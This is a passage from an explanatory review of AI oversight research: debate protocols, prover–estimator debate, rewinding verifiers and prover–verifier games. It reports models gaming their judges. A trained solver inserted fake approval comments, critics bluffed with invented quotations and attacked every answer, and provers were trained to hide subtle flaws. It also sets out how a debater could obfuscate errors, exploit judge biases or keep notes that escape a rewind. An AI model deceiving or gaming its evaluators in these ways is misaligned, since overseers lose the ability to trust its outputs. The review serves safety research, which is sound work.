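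They found no solution to *obfuscated arguments*, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong but neither can find the faulty step. Suppose the question is whether a very large number is prime, and the number is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, without revealing its factors. Alice claims it is prime anyway. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and says that none contains a factor. Bob knows she is wrong about at least one range, but he can't say which without factoring the number, which is practically impossible.

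Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would defeat debate, because a judge could learn to distrust it. But debaters managed something similar on every physics question the team studied. The dishonest debater picks a subclaim that would probably be true if their answer were right and has about a 50 per cent chance of being true if their answer is wrong. They then argue that the subclaim is true and that their answer follows from it. If the answer is wrong, the error may be in the subclaim or in the step from it to the answer, and neither debater knows which. If each move doubles the number of places where the error could be, ten moves produce about a thousand.

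If one of 1,000 subclaims is false, a judge with time to check 20 has a 2 per cent chance of finding it. Bob cannot improve those odds, because he can honestly say only that each subclaim has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong. An honest argument with 1,000 true subclaims looks almost the same to the judge, since it passes the 20 checks every time and the dishonest one passes 98 per cent of the time. A judge who starts out thinking the two equally likely, and sees all 20 checks pass, should still put the chance of dishonesty at 49.5 per cent.

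Dividing the argument into levels doesn't help. If Alice makes ten subclaims, supports each with ten more, and supports each of those with another ten, there are 1,000 at the bottom level. If Bob guesses at each level, he reaches the false one in 1 debate out of 1,000. Alice wins the rest, so training mostly rewards the obfuscation.

The judge does much better when the conclusion does not depend on every detail. Suppose the conclusion is wrong only if at least 100 of the 1,000 subclaims are false. When it is wrong, a judge who checks 20 subclaims at random would find a false one about 88 per cent of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can be trusted only when an argument is small enough for a random search to find a single flaw, or robust enough to fail only if it has many flaws. They think many important decisions rest on arguments of neither kind. For instance, experts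 are often justifiably confident in a conclusion without being able to write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step.

### Writing the whole argument out

One way to avoid obfuscation is to make the debaters write out the full argument in steps small enough for a person to judge. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proves that this can work, under certain assumptions, even when the debaters have limited computing power. An honest debater can point to a wrong step, and a person then judges only that step, so the number of human judgements stays constant however long the argument is.

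Such a long text is difficult to produce. For a software change, the model would have to explain how and why every piece of code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the version people can judge may be too long for a model to write, even when the model's own reasoning is short. If the model's reasoning takes 10,000 steps and the version people can judge takes the square of that, the model would have to write 100 million steps. Debaters could expand only the parts in dispute, but then a dishonest debater could again hide a flaw in the parts that nobody has written out.

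### Prover–estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, let the debaters expand only part of the argument but no longer require Bob to find the flaw. He only has to estimate how likely each subclaim is to be true. Alice, the *prover*, chooses which subclaim to examine. A debate goes as follows:

1. Alice says whether the original claim is true, and Bob, the *estimator*, gives a probability that it is. Alice earns a small reward, which is larger on average the more Bob's estimate agrees with her.
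2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right. She also breaks the claim into a few subclaims that together settle it.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. Software draws a set of true-or-false answers from Bob's probabilities and works out whether the claim would be true (1) or false (0) if those answers were correct. This result determines the reward for the round.
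5. Alice picks one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat with that subclaim and Bob's probability for it.
6. In the last round, a human judgement replaces the result drawn from Bob's probabilities.

Write p for Bob's earlier probability and z for the result. Alice's reward in each round is

weight × s × (z − p)

where s is +1 if she said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". Bob loses whatever Alice gains. She therefore profits only if Bob's new estimates contradict his old one, or the human contradicts him, and she predicted the direction. The weight increases every round, so if Bob keeps up a false estimate for several rounds, the loss when it comes out exceeds what he gained before.

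Bob can stop Alice from gaining by obfuscation even if he doesn't know where the flaw in her argument is. Suppose Alice supports a false claim with ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and nobody can tell which. Bob gives the original claim a probability of 0 and each subclaim a probability of 0.9, adding that exactly one is false. His estimates are consistent, so Alice gains nothing from comparing them. She picks a subclaim for the human to judge and says that 0.9 is too low. Nine times in ten the subclaim is true and she gains 0.1, but one time in ten it is false and she loses 0.9, so her average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

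But suppose all ten subclaims are true, Alice knows it, and Bob gives the same estimates. She now gains only 0.1 every time, even though Bob gave a true claim a probability of 0. If each subclaim depends on ten more, he can spread his error further, and her gain in the last round falls to 0.01.

#### The guarantee and its condition

This is why the guarantee requires *stability*. A breakdown into subclaims is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of differing from the truth,

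P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε

If ten subclaims must all be true, errors of 0.1 in each can make the conclusion certainly false, so ρ is 10. Ten subclaims never require a higher ρ, because the conclusion can change only if at least one of them does. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with the question of whether most studies of a drug support it. If two-thirds do, the majority disappears only if at least a quarter of those are wrong, so ρ is 4 regardless of the number of studies.

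For a debate with d levels, the theorem has two parts:

- An honest Alice who knows the answers to all her subclaims, and whose breakdown is ρ-stable, earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever Bob does. This holds for nearly all questions.
- For any Alice, there is a Bob, needing not much more computation than she does, who limits her average reward to A/ρ^(d+1) + η. A is the share of questions she answers correctly, and η is an error term that shrinks as Bob uses more computation.

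With ρ = 2 and three levels, an honest Alice earns at least 1/16, or about 0.063. An Alice who is right 60 per cent of the time earns at most 0.038 plus η, so an honest Alice earns more as long as η is small. With ρ = 10, an honest Alice is guaranteed only 0.0001, and developers would need very many debates to detect the difference.

Stability is therefore poor when every step has to be right, as in a long mathematical proof. Bob can then defeat a correct argument by casting a little doubt on each step. The second part of the theorem doesn't require stability, so the protocol remains safe but rejects some true claims. Alice needs only one stable way to break down a claim, but she may be unable to find one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Lean for mathematical subclaims and debate for the less precise ones.

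(The first version of the theorem, from 2025, was wrong because it defined stability incorrectly. Three researchers who later joined the paper found and corrected the error.)

The theorem also has practical weaknesses. Its limit on Bob's size grows in proportion to 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per level. That factor is about 33,000 for five subclaims and a billion for ten. A much smaller Bob might be enough, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists by constructing him with a procedure that needs the correct answers, so nobody could use that procedure on the questions for which they need debate. It is not known whether ordinary training would find such a Bob.

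The guarantee also applies only to average rewards, so the judge may still side with the wrong debater on a particular question. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) proposes a successor with worst-case guarantees.

### When the human judge is wrong

All these results depend on somebody judging the last step correctly. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) observe in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that theories of debate define what is correct by human judgement. If people share a false belief, the wrong answer can win even when the debaters follow every rule.

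Asking a judge the same question several times reduces random mistakes but not consistent ones, as with repeated proof checks, and debate can make the consistent ones matter more. If a judge is consistently wrong about 10 of an argument's 1,000 final questions, a random check will rarely pick one of them, but a debater who knows the judge's biases can steer the debate towards one.

Irving and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that people tend to accept an argument if they already believe its conclusion, so if a judge believes a false opening statement, it may be hard to change their mind. They suggested training the judges, using several of them, giving more weight to the better ones, and identifying the questions that people cannot judge reliably. Using several judges helps only if they don't share the same bias.

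This problem is central to the UK AI Security Institute's plan to use debate as part of a *safety case*, which the institute's researchers define as a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular deployment (quoted in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) infers a system's honesty from its success at debate. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) notes that this inference depends on further assumptions about training and deployment.

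*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Hilton and Irving, 2025) sets out what the theory of debate assumes about people. Debate is a shortcut to the result of a slow procedure that breaks a question down completely and asks a person about every final piece. That result therefore has to be safe despite the person's errors. Asking more often can reduce random errors, but the theory has to assume that there are not too many systematic errors in unknown places. Hilton and Irving say that both the safety case and Anthropic's research agenda identify systematic errors as a weak point, and they look for changes to debate that would partly make up for them.

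Two later criticisms concern the wider plan. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that debate can handle the hardest judgements in alignment research, because it has no good way of combining pieces of evidence that may share an error. This is a serious objection because a safety case has to combine a lot of evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* objects that alignment safety cases tend to justify a system after it has been built, whereas engineers in established safety-critical industries use safety cases to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life.

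### Rewinding a single model

Debate also assumes that one of the two models argues for the truth. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops protocols with only one model, the prover, which may be dishonest. These require much more work from the verifier, the person or program checking the answer. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) reduces that work by relying on the ability to save an AI model's state and restore it later.

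The method applies to long computations that call for many human judgements, provided that the result is ε-robust, meaning that it stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the judgements change. The prover first fixes a complete record of the computation, including the answer it claims a person would give to each question. The verifier then asks for small pieces of the record, and before each request it resets the prover to its state when it fixed the record.

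The prover therefore has no access to the verifier's other questions, so it cannot adjust one answer to fit another. The saved copies in Barnes and Christiano's debates prevent this in a similar way.

The verifier uses some requests to test whether the record is a valid computation that leads to the claimed result. The prover stores the record in an error-correcting code, so a faulty record has problems in many places and a few requests can detect them. The verifier also gets real answers to a random sample of the human questions and compares them with the prover's. If the record is valid but the result is wrong, more than a share ε of the prover's answers must be wrong. With ε at 10 per cent, checking 18 random questions finds at least one wrong answer 85 per cent of the time, whether the computation contains a thousand questions or a million. Repeating the procedure makes the chance of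 missing a false result as small as needed.

Guan and colleagues tested how much computation the method requires, using an image classifier in place of the person. The classifier guessed a handwritten digit from six visible pixels, and the computation took a majority vote over as many as 67 million such guesses. The verifier needed only about 76 guesses, regardless of the size of the vote. At the largest size, it took an eighth of the time needed to run the computation directly, while the prover took about 59 times as long. The test shows that the method can be efficient for the verifier, but the researchers acknowledge that a verifier could estimate a simple majority just as well by sampling guesses itself, without a prover.

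Robustness also gives some protection against systematic human error. If people are consistently wrong about less than a fraction ε of the questions, the result is the same as if they had been right about all of them. But like prover–estimator debate, the method helps little when every step of an argument matters, because if one wrong answer in 1,000 can change the result, the verifier has to check all 1,000.

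The guarantee fails if the prover can store information somewhere that the verifier does not rewind. The verifier can exactly restore a model that only exchanges text with it, but an agent that can write files or message other agents could leave itself a record of the questions it has already answered.

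## What happened when debate was used in training

The theorems about debate assume skilled debaters, so they cannot show what happens when language models learn to debate from a fallible judge. Most early experiments didn't show this either, because they involved no training. In a common design, which the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes, the judge answers a question about a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words without reading it. Two debaters who have read the story argue for different answers and can show the judge verified quotations. Researchers compare this with *consultancy*, in which one model argues unopposed for an answer that is right half the time.

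Studies of debate have had mixed results, as Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) recount in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates between people did not significantly help human judges. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate helped when the debaters were skilled people, but not when they were copies of GPT-4. Khan and colleagues (2024) had more success with models debating a text hidden from the judge. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) reported less consistent benefits when the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Some of debate's earlier success may therefore have come from giving judges evidence they lacked. In 2023 Anthropic trained debaters and saw no significant gain in judges' accuracy, but *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*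 (2024) reported one.

Tests with untrained debaters cannot show how well a judge resists exploitation, because training reinforces whichever arguments the judge overrates. Debate also adds a second player that can learn to exploit the judge, so a judge that does well at the start may do badly after a few hundred training steps.

### Training with and without a critic

Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was not trained and could solve about 66 per cent of the problems on its own. The model being trained started slightly below that level and soon passed it. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results, because a developer who had answers to train on would not need a judge.

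In the baseline, the policy played "Alice", who wrote a solution, and the judge decided whether her final answer was correct. In the debate version, the same policy also played "Bob", who wrote a critique of the solution for the judge to read. The judge voted eight times. If six votes went to Alice, she earned 0.75 and Bob earned 0.25. Both players could reason privately before writing. Bob's critique was limited to 50, 100 or 150 words, and he lost reward for exceeding the limit.

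To track the quality of the judge's verdicts, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FN are the numbers of right answers that the judge accepts and rejects, and FP and TN are the same for wrong answers. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts have no relation to the truth scores 0. In the earlier example, the policy gets 200 of 1,000 questions right. The evaluator's MCC is 0.73 when it accepts 180 right answers and 80 wrong ones. It drops to 0 when training raises the accepted wrong answers to 720, because right and wrong answers are then equally likely to pass.

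Without a critic, Alice's reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell steadily, and her accuracy rose and then declined. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer and accuracy levelled off instead of falling. On problems kept out of training, accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent with debate and 72.6 per cent without it. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3 per cent, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap (2.1 points out of 4.7).

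These peaks come from four debate runs, three baseline runs and one run with correct answers. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9 per cent probability that debate's peak is really higher, but they acknowledge this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. They consider the levelling-off more important than the extra two points. A developer without the answers cannot tell when accuracy peaks, so cannot stop training then.

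The comparison is slightly uneven. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep two-player training stable, and they used only half of each batch to train Alice's solutions. Slower learning may explain some of the delay in exploitation, but probably not all of it. When the researchers played earlier and later versions of Alice and Bob against each other, Alice seemed to have stopped improving about 40 per cent of the way through training, and her accuracy held up after that.

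### What Alice learned

In the baseline, Alice learned to write comments inside her solution as if she were Bob or the judge. Thirty per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of her solutions contained these comments, and by the 60 per cent mark almost all did. Meanwhile, the judge's own explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In one problem, a boss puts letters 1 to 9 on top of a secretary's pile, in order, over the course of a day. The secretary always types the top letter and has typed letter 8 by lunch, and the task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch. Alice assumed that letter 9 always comes next, followed by whichever of the first seven letters remain, which gives 2⁷ = 128 orders. But the secretary may already have typed letter 9, or it may arrive at any point in the afternoon. For each set of k letters remaining from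 the first seven, there are therefore k + 2 possible orders rather than one, and the total is 704. The real judge accepted Alice's solution, in which she had also written that Bob couldn't find any flaws and that the judge thought the logic was good.

With a real critic, Alice did not develop this habit, although she still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. Bob often pointed out steps she had skipped. In one late debate, Alice found the minimum of an expression by assuming a value that no three positive numbers can produce. Bob explained the mistake in fewer than 100 words, and the judge correctly ruled against her.

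Two simpler remedies did worse than the baseline. Showing the judge two solutions and asking it to pick the better one led to faster exploitation, and making Alice write short numbered steps lowered her peak accuracy. Preliminary debates with a fixed critic, or with draws allowed, did no better than the baseline, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that Bob has to train alongside Alice.

What a policy learned from a judge also carried over to new problems more fully than what it learned from correct answers. Under the judge, the reward on new problems stayed close to the reward on training problems, while the gap was much larger for training on correct answers. This may be because the same trick can fool a judge on almost any question, while a mathematical technique helps with only some. If so, a few exploitable problems in a training set could damage a policy's behavior on many other problems.

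### Weaker judges and misleading instructions

Kenton and colleagues repeated the experiment with a weakened judge, turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The policy exploited this judge faster. Adding Bob's critique helped, and letting Alice reply to the critique helped more. With both, accuracy nearly matched that of the ordinary judge with a critique alone. The reply made no difference with the ordinary judge, which was already doing well without it.

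The debates were poor. Bob mostly bluffed, making up quotations from Alice's solution or falsely claiming she had misread the question. Alice's replies used bold type, capitals and accusations. Yet her solutions improved, and the judge focused more on the mathematics with her reply than without it. The researchers call this a tentative point in favour of extra turns.

In another set of runs, they told Alice to give convincing wrong answers. Her accuracy started much lower than before but rose to a similar peak with training, because solving the problem was an easier way to win than hiding an error. This also happened without a critic, so the result mainly shows that reward can override an instruction. Accuracy still peaked higher, and the judge was more reliable, in the runs with a critic.

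The researchers also told Bob to mislead the weakened judge. He kept inventing errors throughout training and the judge often believed him, but Alice's accuracy improved about as much as it did with an ordinary Bob. Kenton and colleagues consider this a mild test, because a model that had learned to deceive in earlier training might not give up the habit as easily as one only following a prompt.

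### How the critic exploits the judge

All of these results depend on the limit on Bob's critiques. In preliminary runs without one, his critiques grew much longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards long criticism. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, report that accuracy collapsed. If Bob can get every answer rejected, right and wrong answers both get no reward, so training doesn't favor the right ones.

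Kenton and colleagues expect debate training with current models and protocols to lead players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. The same model with the same judge gave encouraging results with a word limit and useless ones without it, so the structure of debate alone does not protect a judge.

The word limit also has a drawback. Some errors take more than 150 words to explain, so a critic who finds one may have to leave out the reasoning that would convince the judge. The limit did not make Bob honest either. One version of his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did. By the end he rarely conceded, whatever his instructions, because he earned reward only when Alice lost votes. Under the 150-word limit he was more aggressive and occasionally dominated the game, although Alice's accuracy remained stable.

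Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that Bob's honesty is mostly unimportant, because only Alice's first answer matters after training. They compare Bob to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. Alice's answers should become more reliable if they have to withstand such arguments. But they admit that Bob fell short of this ideal and often just insisted, in capitals, that the solution contained a catastrophic flaw.

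Another problem is that Alice and Bob are the same model. Even if developers discard Bob's critiques, the model they release still contains the parameters trained to write them. There is evidence that rewarded cheating can spread to other tasks, so a model that has learned to bluff as Bob might also bluff elsewhere. Training two separate models would avoid this but require twice the memory.

The judge may be the main bottleneck. In a separate experiment, the researchers kept Alice fixed and used the correct answers to train Bob. He learned to classify her solutions as right or wrong reasonably well, but he improved only slowly when they instead rewarded him for bringing the judge to the right verdict. A critic can know whether a solution is right and still struggle to convince a noisy or stubborn judge.

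The results above all concern a simple form of debate, without the recursive subclaims that the theory relies on. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou used reinforcement learning to test prover–estimator debate on long texts with checkable answers. They matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions, but as their title indicates, the protocol did not always work as intended.

### A critic that made the judge worse

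Another team ran a similar experiment in 2026 with a Qwen3 model as both proposer and critic. The proposer's accuracy increased during training, and with a weaker Llama judge it ended up higher than without a critic. But the judge rejected more and more correct solutions, because the critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. In the longer version of the debate, the critic sometimes agreed with the solution at first and then attacked it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

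Accuracy can rise while the judge gets worse, as long as right answers are still rewarded more often than wrong ones. Suppose a judge accepts 90 per cent of right answers and 40 per cent of wrong ones, and the critic's attacks lower those rates to 20 and 2 per cent. The judge now rejects most correct work, but a right answer is ten times as likely to be rewarded as a wrong one, so the proposer still does best by answering correctly.

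Several differences might explain why the judge held up in one experiment and not in the other.

| | Google DeepMind | Qwen experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Hard for the policy at first | Nearly mastered at the start |
| Private reasoning | As long as the policy wants | At most 768 tokens |
| Length of a critique | 50 to 150 words | At most 768 tokens |
| Last speaker | Bob, or Alice when she can reply | The critic |
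| Judge's reliability | Stable for much longer than without a critic | Fell |

Kenton and colleagues emphasise that the Qwen policy had little left to learn. They think this led the other team to limit the policy's private reasoning, which made the task artificially hard. When most solutions are already correct, a critic has few real errors to find and can win more often only by attacking correct solutions. The longer critiques may have mattered at least as much, since Bob also came to dominate the game when he could write freely. The explanation remains uncertain because the Qwen results come from one random seed and no experiment has varied these features one at a time.

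### Does the critic need training?

Training runs are expensive, so researchers at Arcadia Alignment used best-of-N as a cheaper stand-in. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. In some versions it also wrote 20 rebuttals to each critique, bringing the total to about 52,500 texts and the cost to around $500 per question. A weaker judge, Qwen3.6-35B, then scored the results.

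If J(a, c) is the judge's score for solution a after it reads critique c, a critic with unlimited choice picks the critique that makes J lowest. The proposer then picks the solution that does best against its worst critique:

max over a of [min over c of J(a, c)]

The researchers could increase the number of solutions or critiques separately, and so apply more pressure to one side than the other.

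When the proposer chose the solution the judge scored highest, accuracy on LiveCodeBench programming problems fell as the judge's scores rose. Adding a critic prevented this and raised accuracy. It also reduced exploitation on formal proofs in Lean. But selecting the most damaging critique instead of an ordinary one made almost no difference. A rebuttal helped with programming and with visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 but lowered accuracy on the proofs.

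This seems to conflict with Google DeepMind's result that a fixed critic did no better than having no critic. The results may differ because best-of-N can only choose among solutions the model already writes, while reinforcement learning can gradually move the model toward a style that a fixed critic never flags. An untrained critic may therefore be good enough against ten or twenty samples but inadequate over a long training run. The evidence on both sides is thin. Arcadia's main results cover only 28 questions and a judge that could not reason before answering, and Google DeepMind mentions its fixed critics only as a preliminary experiment.

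Elasky and colleagues studied when an untrained critic helps a judge. They tested five pairs of models, each with a stronger debater and a weaker judge, on programming problems and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The critic could agree or disagree with the proposed answer. In three of the five pairs, adding the critic raised the judge's macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, by 7 to 16 points over consultancy. Most of the benefit came from rejecting more wrong answers, as the judge's false-positive rate fell by 7 to 10 points while its false-negative rate hardly changed.

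The other two pairs gained nothing, because in both the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges also did less checking of their own. Without a critic, gpt-oss-20B worked through the problem itself in 67 to 82 per cent of the cases where its verdict was correct. With a critic, that fell to between 16 and 31 per cent, and the judge mostly summarised what the two sides had said.

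This complicates the argument that checking is easier than producing. In all five pairs, including the two where debate failed, the stronger model was better at checking answers than at finding them. Debate's success depended on whether the stronger model checked answers better than the judge did. A developer can measure that in advance on problems with known answers, although five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a later account that adds a mathematics task, defines the condition by the judge's ability, which must be above a certain level for the judge to benefit.

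In these tests, the judge reached the same verdict on 94 to 99 per cent of questions whether it read the whole debate or only the opening statements. Because the debaters were not trained, this result does not rule out a benefit from later speeches in training, where Alice's replies helped the handicapped judge.

### Human judges, model judges and panels

The judges in all these recent experiments were language models. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) compared them with people in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements for three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. Each judge picked a statement before and after the debate. The researchers arranged for about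 half of the human judges to start with a false belief about the general topic.

| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma are statistically significant. Among people who heard from a single consultant instead, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, so only debate helped. But the percentages for the human debate group correspond to 38 and then 53 correct answers from 92 people, and 53 out of 92 is not clearly better than guessing. The group also started below 50 per cent, so a debate that merely left everyone unsure would have produced almost 9 points of the 16-point gain. The consultancy group started above 50 per cent and could not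 have gained in this way.

The model judges already knew most of the answers, which left debate little to correct, so Carro and colleagues instructed some of them to hold a false belief. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall accuracy from 50 to 60 per cent but did not improve Claude Sonnet 4's. The prompt told the models both to answer from their assigned perspective and to change their minds if the arguments were good enough, so a judge that kept its original answer may only have been following instructions. The evidence therefore doesn't fully support the title's contrast between people and models. The experiment still shows that debate can worsen a model judge's answers, even when the debaters haven't been trained to exploit the judge.

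Carro and colleagues also tried panels of judges, which theorists have suggested as a defence against debaters who exploit one judge's biases. When they combined the individual human verdicts by vote, accuracy went from 43.1 per cent before the debate to 62.5 per cent after it. Giving more weight to confident judges raised accuracy after the debate to 65.3 per cent. Letting the judges discuss the debate did not improve accuracy further.

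Panels of models gained much less, as one would expect if their errors overlap. Going from three judges to seven did not significantly improve results. Requiring three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to agree lowered their accuracy from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent, because judges tended to give in to the majority. In panels of seven copies, 16.5 per cent of judges in a correct minority abandoned their answer during discussion, while 8.6 per cent of those in a wrong minority corrected theirs.

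Mixed panels of different models did better. Only 11.1 per cent of their judges in a correct minority changed their minds, compared with 27.8 per cent of those in a wrong minority. Discussion raised the accuracy of these seven-judge panels from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent, but they had scored 61.3 per cent before reading the debate, so the overall gain was only 3 points. The mixed panels also had varied personas, so it is impossible to tell whether the different models or the personas were responsible.

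### Letting the models settle the disagreement

Since debate rewards persuasion, one alternative is to ask the models to cooperate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave two models a question they disagreed on. In each round, the models identified the point their disagreement depended on, and each could then keep its answer or adopt the other's. After at most five rounds, a weaker judge read the discussion and chose an answer.

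The researchers used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which exactly one of the two models had been right. The judges' average accuracy was 62.1 per cent after cooperation, 57.0 per cent after reading separate arguments from the two models, 49.2 per cent after a debate with fixed positions, and 19.6 per cent without help. Choosing at random between the two models' answers would give 50 per cent, so debate did not help these judges identify which model was right. With stronger judges, debate did slightly better than cooperation.

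Cooperation worked largely by taking the decision away from the judge. The models reached agreement on at least 96 per cent of the questions, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, then accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. Always trusting the better model in each pair would have given 64.6 per cent accuracy, slightly more than the whole procedure achieved.

Jiang and colleagues assume that both models are trying to find the truth, and they warn that the models may agree on a wrong answer. They did not use the method in training, where that assumption would be hardest to maintain. If the judge accepts almost anything the models agree on, a developer who rewards them for winning its approval is rewarding them for agreeing, and two copies of one model can learn to agree without being right.

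## Training the evaluator against a model that tries to fool it

Google DeepMind's debate experiments trained the debaters but not the judge, so the judge kept its weaknesses. A *prover–verifier game* also trains the evaluator, called the verifier. A second model, the prover, learns to write wrong answers that the verifier will accept. The verifier then learns to reject those answers, and the prover has to find new ones.

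### Who commits first

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proposed the prover-verifier game for yes-or-no questions. A powerful but untrusted prover sends a message about the question to a weaker, trusted verifier, which then answers. Training rewards the verifier for answering correctly and the prover for getting a "yes", even when the correct answer is no. The two therefore cooperate when the correct answer is yes and compete when it is no. Debate instead sets two models against each other.

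In one task, a verifier had to decide whether a 10-by-10 image contained a plus sign of a certain colour. The verifier could examine only part of the image, so it needed the prover to tell it where to look. In a good protocol, the prover names a place and the verifier says yes only if it finds the right plus there. A dishonest prover can then at best point to something that resembles the right plus.

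Whether the players have a reason to adopt this protocol depends on which of them commits to a strategy first. Suppose the prover does, and the correct answer to half the questions is yes. The prover's loss is −ln of the probability that the verifier says yes. If the prover's messages make the verifier 90 per cent sure of the truth, the prover's average loss is (−ln 0.9 − ln 0.1)/2, or 1.20. If the messages contain no information, the verifier can only guess, and the loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.69, so the prover does best by sending uninformative messages.

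If the verifier commits to a strategy first, it can choose to check whatever place the prover names, and the prover then does best by naming the right place whenever there is one. But the verifier must commit before it sees the question. Otherwise it can settle on the correct answer and never learn to check anything. If both commit at once, this protocol is stable, but so is an outcome in which the prover sends noise and the verifier ignores it, because neither gains by changing its strategy alone.

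Anil and colleagues used the simultaneous version in their experiments because it was easier to compute. To test whether the verifier had learned a sound rule, they froze it and either kept training the prover or optimised the messages directly. On the image task, the verifier resisted at least 99 per cent of these attacks, while one trained with a prover that always cooperated resisted none.

### What the equilibrium theorem promises

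Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, adapted the game at OpenAI for problems with many possible answers. Write π(x) for the prover's solution to problem x, c(x, z) for the correctness of a solution z (1 if right, 0 if wrong), and v(x, z) for the verifier's score, from 0 to 1. They require two properties:

- **Completeness:** for every x, c(x, π(x)) = 1 and v(x, π(x)) = 1.
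- **Soundness:** for every prover π′ of the same kind and every x, if c(x, π′(x)) = 0, then v(x, π′(x)) = 0.

In words, the helpful prover solves every problem and the verifier accepts its solutions, while no prover in the same family can get a wrong solution accepted. A sound verifier therefore has a false-positive rate of zero for every prover in the family, including those trained against it.

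They prove that the two properties hold exactly when the players are at a *verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which the verifier commits first, the prover responds as well as it can, and neither can then do better. If the verifier gave any credit to a wrong solution, a prover rewarded for misleading it would switch to that solution, so the players would not be at equilibrium.

The theorem assumes that the prover can be any function from problems to solutions, and its proof needs a verifier that can reach zero error. Anil and colleagues likewise assume that a complete and sound verifier exists. But scalable oversight has to establish whether a weak evaluator can check a strong model's work. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will find the equilibrium. Kirchner and colleagues train the players in turn and hope for an approximate, local equilibrium, and Anil and colleagues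 warn that systems deployed before reaching equilibrium could behave unexpectedly.

*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) shows that the original result of Anil and colleagues also depends on restricting the players' strategies, for example by requiring that the prover never randomise its message. Without such restrictions, an equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid protocol. Hammond and Adam-Day restore the link by scoring both players on their worst question instead of their average one. In a valid protocol, the chance of a wrong rejection and the chance of a wrong acceptance must add up to less than 1. This looks like the condition M + F < 1, under which random errors leave the training signal pointing the right way, but it must hold for every question and against every prover.

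### One model in two roles

Kirchner and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, with a verifier that had received about a thousandth of the prover's training compute in their main experiment. The tasks were grade-school maths problems with known answers, half for training the prover and half for the verifier. Each round has two phases:

1. A fresh copy of the small model learns to score right solutions above wrong ones. The solutions come from the starting prover and the provers of all earlier rounds, with equal numbers of right and wrong.
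2. A fresh copy of the large model trains against this verifier. Its instructions tell it at random to be *helpful* or *sneaky*. The sneaky version asks for a subtle flaw that changes the answer, supposedly as a study aid.

The new prover's solutions then join the data for the next verifier.

The prover's reward depends on V′, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for a group of solutions to the same problem. If V′ is zero or less, the reward is −1, whether the prover is helpful or sneaky. If V′ is positive, a helpful prover gets V′ for a right solution and −V′ for a wrong one, and a sneaky prover gets the reverse.

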